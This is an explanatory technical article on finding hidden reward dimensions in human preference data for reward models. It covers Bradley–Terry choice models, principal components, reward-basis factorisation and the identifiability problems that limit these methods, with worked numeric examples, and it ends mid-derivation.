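# Finding hidden reward dimensions in preference data without attribute labels

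## Reward models, pairwise choices and hidden dimensions

Developers train AI assistants partly on human choices. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The prompt, the answers and the pick make up a preference pair. Developers use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, which scores answers, to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones. They then adjust the assistant until its answers score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), the practical reason for starting from choices is that people are better at choosing between two answers than at writing a good one.

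A preference pair usually records which answer a person chose, but not why. People choose for many reasons and weigh them differently. Several research groups have therefore tried to recover the separate reasons from the choices alone, using statistical methods that don't require anyone to rate answers on named qualities first. If this works, developers can see what a reward model rewards and adapt an assistant to a new person from a handful of choices.

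### What one choice leaves open

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. One answer reads, "Yes. Cool it fast, bag it, eat it within a month." The other thanks the user for a great question, explains the science of starch over three paragraphs and closes with good wishes. The user picks the blunt answer. They may have wanted something short, disliked the flattery, liked getting a time limit, or chosen that answer because it was on the left of the screen, but the record is the same in each case.

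*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Anyone hearing of this choice assumes that small classes mattered and alphabetical order did not, using background knowledge without noticing. The standard statistical model of choice lacks that knowledge, so it treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible cause.

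That standard model is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x,y) for the reward, or score, of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is then

P(a beats b) = exp r(x,a) / [exp r(x,a) + exp r(x,b)] = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the gap between the scores counts, so a reward model compares answers to the same prompt and its scores have no absolute zero.

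To score an answer, a language model first turns the prompt and answer into an embedding φ(x,y), a long list of numbers that represents them internally. The simplest reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, giving the score r = w·φ(x,y). The list of weights, w, is called a reward direction because it is a vector in the same space as the embeddings. The difference vector, z, is the embedding of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry probability of the observed choice then simplifies to σ(w·z). Training finds the w that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to logistic regression on the difference vectors.

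Real embeddings are large. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 2,048 numbers per answer for a small Gemma model and 4,096 for a Llama model. For a simpler example, suppose an embedding has just two numbers, one for brevity and one for politeness. If the blunt rice answer is (0.9, 0.2) and the polite one is (0.3, 0.8), then z = (0.6, −0.6). Here are three people who would make the same choice between these answers with the same probability, along with what each would do with another pair, in which the answers are equally long and one is politer by 0.6.

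| Person | w | w·z for the rice pair | Chance of picking the blunt answer | Chance of picking the politer of two equally long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only for brevity | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Dislikes politeness | (0, −2) | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Likes both, brevity more | (3, 1) | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Any w whose first number exceeds its second by 2 fits the rice choice equally well, even the w of a person who enjoys politeness. The equal-length pair separates the three people because its answers differ in politeness but not in length. If every short answer in a dataset is also blunt, no such pair exists, and more data of the same kind will not help tell the three people apart.

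Some evidence supports this worry. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits annotators reward, reports scores of 0.26 for verbosity and 0.15 for politeness in PRISM, a dataset described below. Positive scores mean that annotators favour the trait.

### Why not simply ask for reasons?

One remedy is to collect attribute labels, which are ratings by a person or a machine of one named quality of an answer. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each sample had 3.41 annotators on average, and the team and its contractor discarded roughly half of all annotations. The rest covered 10,681 prompts with two answers each. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators on coherence began at 0.169 and reached only 0.428 after retraining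 and filtering. Correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.94, so these two labels carried almost the same information. A plain preference pair is cheap by comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that one takes between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and costs between $0.10 and $0.70.

Cost alone is a weaker argument against collecting detailed labels than it seems, however. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to compare two long answers, highlight the passages they liked or disliked, and tick reasons. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for the comparison alone, because most of the effort goes into reading. But agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. The researchers do not interpret this as outright disagreement, since annotators may leave out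 reasons they would accept if someone suggested them. One person's ticks are therefore an incomplete account of why an answer won. Labelling with a language model saves money, but Luo and colleagues warn that it can introduce biases of its own.

The list of attributes is a bigger problem than the price. CH-Wang and colleagues based their list of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one on a pilot with three annotators. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, object that any list fixed in advance limits what researchers can discover, and human judgement has quirks that nobody thinks to list. People's general statements about what they value also don't closely match their behaviour. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked participants how important various qualities were, and after each conversation asked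 which of those qualities had decided their choice. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly, though the researchers say the design of the task may be partly responsible.

### Two things called a latent dimension

Researchers who go looking for unlabelled reasons say that they are after "latent" or hidden dimensions. The phrase covers two different things.

A hidden dimension can be a way in which answers differ, such as length, caution or humor. A method can find such patterns in a pool of anonymous preference pairs. The term can also mean a way in which people differ, as when some want caution and others find it tiresome. To detect this, a researcher needs several choices from each person and a record of who made each one.

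Suppose a hundred people compare the two equally long answers from the table. Fifty like politeness, with w = (0, 2), and pick the politer answer 77% of the time. The other fifty dislike it, with w = (0, −2), and pick that answer 23% of the time. The pooled votes split evenly, as they would if none of the hundred cared about politeness. The two groups can be told apart if each vote is linked to the person who cast it and twenty votes are collected from each person.

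The dimensions along which answers differ need not be the ones along which people's preferences differ. Answers vary a good deal in factuality, for example, but most participants in the survey by Kirk and colleagues agreed that it matters. Most also agreed that fluency and helpfulness matter, and the average ratings for the three were 86 to 89 out of 100. Ratings varied widely on whether an assistant should reflect the participant's own values, with an average of 54.

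People may also disagree about a quality that the answers they compare all lack. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found that people in five countries vary widely in how far they favour answers that express traditional over secular values, or that emphasise security over self-expression. But when the researchers sampled four answers from a language model in the ordinary way, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no answer on the traditional side, or none on the security side. Choices within those sets cannot show how people differ on the missing value.

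The personal version of the reward model gives each user u their own direction w_u, so that r_u = w_u·φ(x,y). A model fitted to the pooled data has a single w. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that a single w cannot separate the values a population shares from those that vary within it. They split each user's direction into a shared population direction and a personal deviation. A researcher can then test whether the deviations predict anything.

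### Three mathematical tools

**Principal components** are the mutually perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most, in order of variance. Suppose a dataset has four difference vectors: (0.6, −0.6), (−0.6, 0.6), (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1). The first principal component runs along (1, −1) and accounts for 97% of the variance. It contrasts "short and blunt" with "long and polite", a mixture of brevity and politeness that is specific to this dataset. Software usually computes the components by singular value decomposition. The N difference vectors, with their mean subtracted, form the rows of a matrix Z. The decomposition rewrites Z as USVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and S contains the non-negative singular values in decreasing order. The columns of V are the principal components, and each squared singular value divided by N is the variance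 along its component.

The choices hardly affect the principal components, which capture variance rather than preference. A vector z and its opposite −z contribute the same amount to the variance in every direction. Reversing every choice in the data leaves the components unchanged, and reversing only some changes them only by moving the mean. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so Luo and colleagues note that a researcher who wants to use a component w as a reward direction has to consider both w and −w.

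**Low-rank factorisation** starts from a table of scores, with a row for each person and a column for each answer. A table for a thousand people and ten thousand answers has ten million cells, nearly all of them empty. The method assumes that a few hidden dimensions can describe people's tastes. If five are enough, the table P is the product WR, where W holds five weights for each person and R holds five scores for each answer, which reduces ten million numbers to 55,000. If the table were full, singular value decomposition would give the best such approximation. Preference data contain only scattered choices, so *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fits W and R together by making the observed choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

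They also had to change what the columns stand for, because the number of possible answers is enormous. In their version, R is a reward basis, a small set of reward functions that can each score any answer from its embedding. A person's user weights set how much each function counts for them. For a new user, the basis stays fixed and only the few weights need to be fitted. Different bases can lead to identical predictions, so the individual functions are not unique.

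**Sparse autoencoders** are small neural networks that represent a vector as a combination of a few features from a larger set. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), the encoder computes f = ReLU(Wx + b), which means it multiplies the input x by a matrix W, adds a constant b and sets negative results to zero. A decoder then tries to reconstruct x from f. Training improves the reconstruction while limiting how many features are active at once. Unlike principal components, the features need not be perpendicular. Movva and colleagues train such a network on the differences between the embeddings of two answers, without any information about which answer won. Their network has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model then reads pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis".

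Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders, run on pairs pooled across users, find ways in which answers differ, while low-rank factorisation across users tries to find how the people themselves differ. A researcher can combine the two approaches by finding features in the pooled data and then fitting each person's weights on them. Like the factorisation, fitting those weights requires knowing which user made each choice.

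### Three datasets with identities attached

Few datasets record in enough detail who made each choice. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised training, also notes this shortage. Three such datasets come up repeatedly.

PRISM, collected by Kirk and colleagues in late 2023, contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, many of them on values or controversial subjects. They rated up to four answers using a slider that recorded scores from 1 to 100, then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Researchers turn the ratings into preference pairs. The sample is English-speaking and leans towards white, Western and educated people. It also has little data per person. Zhang and colleagues count a median of 19 comparisons per participant and one annotator per prompt. An apparent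 difference in taste between two people may therefore come from what they chose to talk about.

Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built partly to repair these gaps, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The same team separately surveyed the values of 15,000 people in these countries, and later papers sometimes mistakenly give that number as the size of the Community Alignment study. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's choices among identical answers. The team prompted a single model to write several answers at once that represent diverse values, so that the answers would differ in substance.

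The Reddit TL;DR data are older and narrower. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts and recorded which worker made each one. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) counts 23,299 training comparisons from the ten busiest workers, far more per person than PRISM offers. (Bose and colleagues kept 40 workers and report an average of 4,000 labelled pairs for each, which exceeds the original total, so the released files may contain more comparisons than the 2020 paper counted.) However, OpenAI trained and monitored these workers to agree with its researchers about what makes a good summary, so the data contain only the personal taste that this training failed to remove. Workers and researchers agreed on 77% of comparisons, slightly more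 often than the researchers agreed with one another.

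## What theory says comparisons can reveal

In a dataset that improved on all three of these, each person would have made as many choices as a researcher could want, the answers would differ in every way an embedding can express, and people would choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Such data would completely determine each person's reward direction, and they would also determine its length, because a longer direction means more consistent choices. But they would not determine how to split that direction into separate reasons.

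Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if no other value would predict the same choices. This ideal dataset makes people's reward directions identifiable, but not the axes of the reward basis they share.

### One set of predictions, many sets of axes

Let the columns of a matrix V be the K reward directions in a shared basis, and let w be the list of one user's K weights. The user's own reward direction is the product Vw, and a choice with difference vector z has probability σ(z·Vw). Now take any K × K matrix R that has an inverse. Replacing V with VR and w with R⁻¹w gives

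(VR)(R⁻¹w) = V(RR⁻¹)w = Vw.

The reward direction and every prediction are unchanged. R contains K² numbers, so with a basis of five functions, 25 numbers are arbitrary.

For example, the earlier embedding has one number for brevity and one for politeness. Ana, who cares only about brevity, has the reward direction (2, 0), and Ben, who cares only about politeness, has (0, 2). Their directions can be described using a basis with a brevity axis and a politeness axis, or one with the same axes rotated by 45 degrees. The table applies both bases to the rice answers.

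| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | (1, 0): brief | (0.71, 0.71): brief and polite |
| Second axis | (0, 1): polite | (−0.71, 0.71): polite rather than brief |
| Ana's weights | (2, 0) | (1.41, −1.41) |
| Ben's weights | (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Difference between the rice answers along the two axes | (0.6, −0.6) | (0, −0.85) |
| Chance that Ana picks the blunt answer | 0.77 | 0.77 |
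| Chance that Ben picks the blunt answer | 0.23 | 0.23 |

On the original axes, Ana and Ben have nothing in common, since each cares about one quality and is indifferent to the other. On the rotated axes, they equally like answers that are brief and polite, but disagree about which quality should take priority. Both accounts are reasonable, and no comparison between any two answers could support one account over the other.

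Besides rotating the axes, R can swap two of them, stretch one while shrinking the weights on it, or tilt them so that they are no longer perpendicular. It can also reverse an axis, so that a weight of 2 on politeness becomes a weight of −2 on rudeness.

The space that the axes span stays the same throughout. If two basis functions are enough to describe everyone, all the users' reward directions lie in one plane within an embedding space of perhaps 4,096 dimensions. The data determine this plane as long as at least two users' directions point along different lines. From the plane, a researcher can learn how many independent ways people differ and which differences between answers don't affect their rewards, but the plane doesn't determine a natural pair of axes.

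Eldagla and colleagues point out that changing R changes how closely a basis column aligns with the direction for a named concept but doesn't change any prediction, so they interpret only products such as Vw, which don't depend on the choice of axes. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports the same ambiguity during training, when either the basis functions or the user weights tended to grow very large. Adding a penalty on the squared length of each user's weight vector made training more stable. But the penalty is the same for every rotation, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

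### Weights that sum to one

Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. Each user is then a blend of basis functions, for example 75% of one and 25% of another. This rules out many changes of axes, including the rotation in the table, which gives Ana a negative weight. It also rules out reversing or stretching an axis. The requirement doesn't guarantee identifiability in general, although Eldagla and colleagues suggest that it does when they write that dropping it loses identifiability.

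Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, explain that a factorisation with such weights is unique only if it meets further conditions. If each user's reward direction is a point and every user is a blend of K basis functions, all the points lie inside a shape with the basis functions at its corners. This shape is a line segment for two functions and a triangle for three. The corners of any larger shape of the same kind that encloses the points could serve equally well as the basis functions.

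Take two users with reward directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The obvious basis has these same two corners, and each user puts a weight of 1 on one of them. Now move the corners outwards to (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), and give the users weights of (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The first user's direction is

0.75 × (1.5, −0.5) + 0.25 × (−0.5, 1.5) = (1, 0),

exactly as before, and the second user's direction is again (0, 1). All the weights are positive and sum to one. Yet the first corner now penalises politeness, which neither user dislikes. A researcher who put names to these basis functions would report a distaste for politeness that nobody in the data has.

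The weights alone can't show how much people differ, because the corners can move outward by any amount. For any t ≥ 0, Vu Thanh and colleagues' construction changes a weight w to w/(1 + t) + t/((1 + t)K) and moves the corners to compensate. The example uses t = 1. At t = 9, the same two users would have weights of (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), and would look almost identical.

The standard remedy is to choose the smallest shape that encloses all the users. One measure of size is the determinant of VᵀV, which is 1 for the original corners in the example and 4 for the larger ones. Minimising it provably recovers the true corners, apart from their order, if there is no noise, the corners are linearly independent, and the users are "sufficiently scattered". With two basis functions, sufficient scatter means that at least one user is exactly at each corner. With three, the users must be spread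 out enough to enclose the circle that touches each side of the triangle of possible weights at its midpoint, so each function needs at least two users who give it no weight.

These are assumptions about who is in the sample. With two basis functions, the method returns the two most extreme users as the axes, even if everyone in the sample is moderate. *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (Abdolali and Gillis, 2020) requires much less scatter in most cases. Its method looks for the flat faces of the shape that hold the most points. A point on a face represents a user who gives exactly zero weight to one of the functions, so the method still depends on having such users in the sample.

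When the data are noisy, researchers have to trade the size of the shape against the fit, and Vu Thanh and colleagues describe choosing the right balance as nontrivial. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) extends the analysis to noisy data, but requires a stronger scatter condition. Vu Thanh and colleagues instead put limits on the basis, which suits film ratings that run from 1 to 5, but reward scores have no such natural limits. Their uniqueness proof also requires a complete table of ratings, and a table of preferences is almost empty.

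Bose and colleagues' published objective has no term for size, so it does not favour the smaller corners. Their software may even push the corners outwards, because it computes the weights with a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero. No user can therefore sit exactly at a corner, and the corners would have to lie beyond the most extreme users to fit them exactly.

### Choosing axes by convention

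Psychologists met this problem in the 1930s. Louis Thurstone wanted to reduce scores on many mental tests to a few meaningful abilities, using what became known as factor analysis. For example, two factors might summarise many students' results on a long exam, and after a suitable rotation, one might look like linguistic ability and the other like logical ability. Charles Spearman and others objected that every rotation fits the scores equally well. Anderson and Rubin proved this in 1956 for factors with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Rohe and Zeng (2020) recount this history in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* and note that textbooks still repeat the objection but recommend rotation anyway, because it often makes the factors easier to interpret.

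Researchers who want definite axes have to add a rule for choosing them. Requiring perpendicular axes is not enough, since both pairs in the table are perpendicular. Principal component analysis also orders the axes by variance, which determines them except for their signs, unless two components have equal variance. But nothing about human taste implies that separate reasons for a preference are perpendicular in a language model's embedding space.

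Another common rule is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. It looks for a rotation that makes the numbers in each column either large or close to zero. If a_il is the weight of user i on axis l, varimax maximises

Σ_l [ mean over i of a_il⁴ − (mean over i of a_il²)² ],

which is the variance of the squared weights, added up over the axes. For Ana and Ben it equals 8 on the original axes, where each has one large weight and one zero. On the rotated axes it equals 0, because all the weights are the same size. Varimax therefore picks brevity and politeness.

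Principal component analysis of the same two people gives a different answer. Their average direction is (1, 1). Subtracting it leaves (1, −1) for Ana and (−1, 1) for Ben, so the only component is one of the rotated axes, running from "brief rather than polite" to "polite rather than brief". The two standard conventions give different accounts of the same people, and we cannot tell from their choices which is right. When Eldagla and colleagues need axes to interpret, they find the principal axes of users' deviations from the population direction, then apply varimax. The resulting axes depend on these two conventions rather than on the arbitrary basis that training produced.

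Rohe and Zeng show that varimax can also recover the true factors, apart from their order and signs, if certain assumptions hold. Their argument starts from a theorem that James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860: the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after any rotation. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, rotation changes how the data are distributed, so the shape of the distribution can reveal the axes. Varimax needs factors with heavy tails, which means that most values lie close to the average and a few lie far from it. Kurtosis measures this as the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian and must be larger than 3 for varimax to work. Rohe and Zeng prove that any factor that equals zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis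 above 3.

For user weights, that would mean that most people are indifferent to any given axis and a few care about it a great deal, and that a taste for brevity is independent of a taste for flattery. Independence looks doubtful, since people who want short answers may well dislike compliments too. If tastes are independent but follow a bell curve, no amount of data will identify the axes. Han and Zhang (2022) show in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* that even under the right assumptions, success depends on the number of factors, the amount of data and the kurtosis.

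Researchers can partly check for this kind of structure by plotting each pair of factors against each other, as Thurstone advised. If most people care about only one of the two, the points form streaks that radiate from the centre, and a good rotation lines the streaks up with the axes. Thurstone warned that a round cloud "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in the vocabulary of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. The same plots would work for user weights if each person made enough choices to estimate the weights well. With 19 comparisons per person, the median in PRISM, estimation errors could easily blur the streaks.

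Sparse autoencoders also choose axes by assuming sparsity, but they assume that two answers differ in only a few features, rather than that each person gives weight to only a few. This is plausible for features that most answers lack, such as emojis or numbered lists, but less so for length or tone, which differ a little in nearly every pair.

### Why independence is not enough

Machine-learning researchers have studied a broader version of the question by asking whether a network can learn a disentangled representation from images alone. In such a representation, each number tracks one underlying factor, such as an object's colour or size. Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general, even with unlimited data, without assumptions about both the method and the data.

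To see why, suppose we stretch or squeeze the scales of two independent factors until the values of each follow the same bell curve, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and then undo the stretching. Rotating two independent bell curves of equal width gives two independent bell curves, so the new factors have the same distribution as the old ones. But each new factor mixes both of the old ones. A process that generates images from the old factors can generate the same images from the new ones by first reversing these steps. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains, a representation that separates one set of factors must mix up the other, and we can't tell from the images which set is real.

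The theorem applies to independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the work, says a similar result should hold for dependent ones. The theorem also covers arbitrary data, while real data may have structure that leads a method to the right factors. A method may therefore succeed in practice, but only under assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the data alone.

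Rohe and Zeng can recover independent factors despite this result because their factors affect the data only linearly, while the construction above needs non-linear stretching. User weights also enter a reward basis linearly, even when a neural network computes the basis functions, as in the method of Shenfeld and colleagues. The ambiguity in such a basis is limited to the K² numbers in R, provided that the users and the answers both vary enough to need all K functions. The impossibility theorem is more directly relevant to searches that ignore the choices and look for features in difference vectors. Those searches rely only on the shape of the data, and they usually assume that features combine linearly.

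### What pooled choices hide

So far, every choice has come with a name attached. Pooling the choices without names loses more than the axes.

Pairwise comparisons can't reveal how people's tastes are correlated. Someone who likes one blunt answer will probably like another, and a personalised assistant needs to know this to learn from a handful of choices. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) study a model in which people's utilities for a fixed list of answers follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with any pattern of correlations, and each person picks the answer with the highest utility. They prove that for three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations predict the same result for every pair.

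Suppose answers A and B are both blunt and answer C is polite. In one population, tastes for the three answers are unrelated and equally strong. In a second population, everybody likes A and B almost equally, with small quirks deciding between them, and half the people prefer both to C while the rest prefer C. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations. But if people choose the best of all three, each answer wins a third of the time in the first population, while in the second C wins half the time and A and B win a quarter each.

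Counting the unknowns gives the same result. Three answers yield three pairwise percentages, but the model still has four unknown numbers after we fix the zero point and the unit of utility, which no choices can reveal. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the averages and correlations, for any number of answers. The proof relies on the Gaussian assumption and on knowing how often each answer wins in each group of three.

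Asking one person to compare A with B, B with C and A with C would also produce a ranking, if the person's tastes stay the same and the record links the three choices. Some existing data already amount to rankings. In PRISM, for example, participants scored up to four answers side by side. Researchers who split these scores into pairs and then pool them lose the information the theorem requires.

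Pooled choices also don't show why people's answers differ. An even split can come from two groups with fixed, opposing preferences, like the hundred people divided over politeness, or from people who have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish both from a third case, in which people have no stable view and choose differently from one day to the next.

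| Situation | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People decline to answer when they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable views | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference, forced to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Pooled forced choices determine the average preference μ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for an even split. They don't determine stable disagreement τ, which is the variance between people in their average answers, or the share α of people without a preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any values of τ and α are possible as long as α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For example, if 70% of people pick answer A, then μ = 0.4, stable disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84, and the share without a preference could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

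A developer would handle the three situations differently, averaging out unstable views, personalising for fixed camps, and asking a follow-up question where people have no preference. No statistical test on pooled forced choices can show which approach is right.

Asking people the same question twice identifies stable disagreement. If Y₁ and Y₂ are one person's two answers, coded as 1 and −1, then τ is the covariance of Y₁ and Y₂ across people. Equivalently, τ is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person's two answers disagree. For the two fixed camps, this difference is 50 percentage points, so τ = 1. Letting people decline to answer identifies α. Both changes are needed to distinguish all three situations.

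Both remedies work only under certain conditions. Saravanan and colleagues assume that people without a preference are equally likely to choose either option, and that a person's second answer depends only on their stable views and new random variation. Someone who repeats their first answer to seem consistent would violate the second assumption and make disagreement look more stable than it is. The analysis also treats each question separately, which requires a lot of data. Its tests on simulated data use 512 single choices per question, plus up to 64 repeats. By comparison, a prompt in Community Alignment counts as heavily shared if ten people have judged it.

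Models with a reward direction for each user avoid this problem by pooling across questions. They treat someone who picks the shorter answer in twenty different pairs as having a stable taste for brevity, even if no pair came up twice. This is sensible but assumes a person's taste carries over from one prompt to the next. Without repeated questions, a researcher can't easily tell whether a poor fit comes from random choices or from tastes that depend on the subject.

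### Comparisons that allow "incomparable"

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let an expert who compares two courses of action call the first better, the second better, the two equivalent, or the two incomparable. "Incomparable" means that each option is better on some objective. This lets them use hesitation as data, such as when someone can't choose between a fast route and a safe one but may have clear views about both speed and safety.

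The model assigns each option one utility per objective, then takes the difference between the two options on each objective. The sum of these differences determines how likely the expert is to prefer one option, and their standard deviation determines how likely the expert is to call the options incomparable. The predictions depend only on these two quantities, so any transformation that preserves both leaves every prediction unchanged.

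With two objectives, swapping them is the only transformation that preserves both the total and the spread of an option's leads. If one option is ahead by 3 on speed and behind by 1 on safety, the total is 2, and the only other pair with the same total and spread is −1 and 3. The expert's answers are therefore enough to recover both objectives, but not to tell which one is speed.

With three objectives, infinitely many transformations preserve every prediction about every pair. For example, rotating the objectives around the direction (1, 1, 1) can turn the differences (2, −1, −1) into (1.73, −1.73, 0). Both sets of differences add up to zero and have the same spread, as does a whole circle of others. In the first case, one option wins on one objective and loses slightly on the other two. In the second, it wins on one, loses on another and ties on the third. Drago and colleagues prove that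 for three or more objectives, the data cannot rule out any such rotation or reflection. They suspect that any method based on these four responses will fail beyond some small number of objectives.

The total utility is identifiable for any number of objectives, so a system that aims for the best equally weighted total will choose correctly. The part of the utilities that describes conflict between objectives is identifiable only up to scale, even with two objectives. This is because an expert who faces strong conflicts and tolerates them well gives the same responses as one who faces mild conflicts and tolerates them poorly.

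The theorem also assumes that researchers know the number of objectives in advance, that utilities are linear in known features, and that the expert follows this model of choice. An expert who answers "incomparable" out of confusion would violate the last assumption. Finally, the comparisons must be varied enough to include at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences between options, where k is the number of features. For an embedding of 2,048 numbers, that is about 2.1 million, nine times the number of comparisons in Community Alignment.

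## Benchmark tests of principal components

Principal component analysis selects axes by variance alone, so only an experiment can show whether they help predict preferences. Luo and colleagues ran the main experiment, testing a method called Decomposed Reward Models. It treats each principal component of a large preference dataset as a reward direction, then uses as few as five preference pairs to combine these directions for a new purpose.

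### From 550,000 pairs to 100 heads

The method takes embeddings from a backbone, a language model whose parameters stay fixed. Luo and colleagues tried three models as backbones: two reward models, built on Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, and one ordinary chat model, Gemma-2-9B-it.

The researchers ran 550,000 preference pairs through the backbone to get a difference vector for each. People made some of the choices and GPT models made others. For the Gemma-2B model, principal component analysis of the difference vectors gave 2,048 components, one for each number in the embedding. For adaptation, the researchers kept the 50 components with the most variance, along with the reverse of each because the sign of a component is arbitrary. This gave 100 reward directions, or heads, without any neural network training.

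To adapt the model, they take a few preference pairs that show the desired taste and measure how well each head predicts them. The loss of head i is L_i, the average of −log σ(w_i·z) over these examples, and its weight is

k_i = exp(−L_i) / Σ_j exp(−L_j).

The quantity exp(−L_i) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the head gave to the chosen answers. A head that always gives 50% has a loss of 0.69. Suppose there are only two heads, with losses of 0.4 and 0.7. Then exp(−0.4) = 0.67 and exp(−0.7) = 0.50, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 0.57 and 0.43. The second head therefore gets almost half the weight, although it predicts no better than a coin toss.

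The weighting scheme, HyRe, comes from *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024). HyRe trains 100 small heads on one backbone and one dataset, and adds a fixed random network to each head's output so that the heads don't all converge on the same scores. Each head is a slightly different guess at what the training data reward. It uses a few new examples to find which guesses fit the task, and adds less than 1% extra computation.

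HyRe sums losses, whereas Luo and colleagues average them, and it counts errors instead of using log-probabilities. If one head makes one error in five examples and another makes three, HyRe gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Summing makes the weights sharper as examples accumulate. With average losses of 0.4 and 0.7, summing over 15 examples would change the weights from 0.57 and 0.43 to 0.99 and 0.01. In tests by Lee and colleagues on one set of safety questions, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with error counts, but only to 62.3% with log-probabilities, because a single confident mistake can remove almost all of a head's weight. Averaging probably makes this problem less severe in Decomposed Reward Models.

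HyRe's weights can't be negative, so it can't represent a preference outside the range of its heads. In a test on harmlessness, it raised an ensemble's score from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a model fine-tuned for harmlessness reached 73.3%. Including the reverse of every component removes this limit within the space that the 50 components span.

If a head has loss L and an average lead of m, where m is the average of w·z over the examples, then the reversed head's loss is exactly L + m. Together, the two act like a single head with a weight proportional to exp(−L) − exp(−L − m), which is about m/2 when the leads are small. Summing over all 50 components gives roughly the average difference vector of the examples, projected onto the 50-dimensional space. So the adapted model roughly averages five difference vectors, discards most dimensions, and scores new answers along the result.

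Any other set of 50 perpendicular axes in that space would give nearly the same scores, as expected from the rotation ambiguity. Good results after adaptation are therefore evidence that the space is useful, but not that the individual components mean anything.

### The argument linking components to preferences

Luo and colleagues justify using components with a short derivation, which they offer as evidence that fitting a reward direction resembles finding a principal component. They start from the usual training objective, with a penalty λ on the squared length of w:

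J(w) = mean of log σ(w·z) − λ|w|².

At the best w, the slope of J is zero:

mean of (1 − σ(w·z))z − 2λw = 0.

When w·z is small, 1 − σ(w·z) is close to ½ + c(w·z) for some constant c. The researchers also assume that the difference vectors average to zero, which removes the ½. This leaves

cΣw = 2λw, or Σw = (2λ/c)w,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the difference vectors. Principal components satisfy an equation of this form, in which the number multiplying w on the right is the variance along the component.

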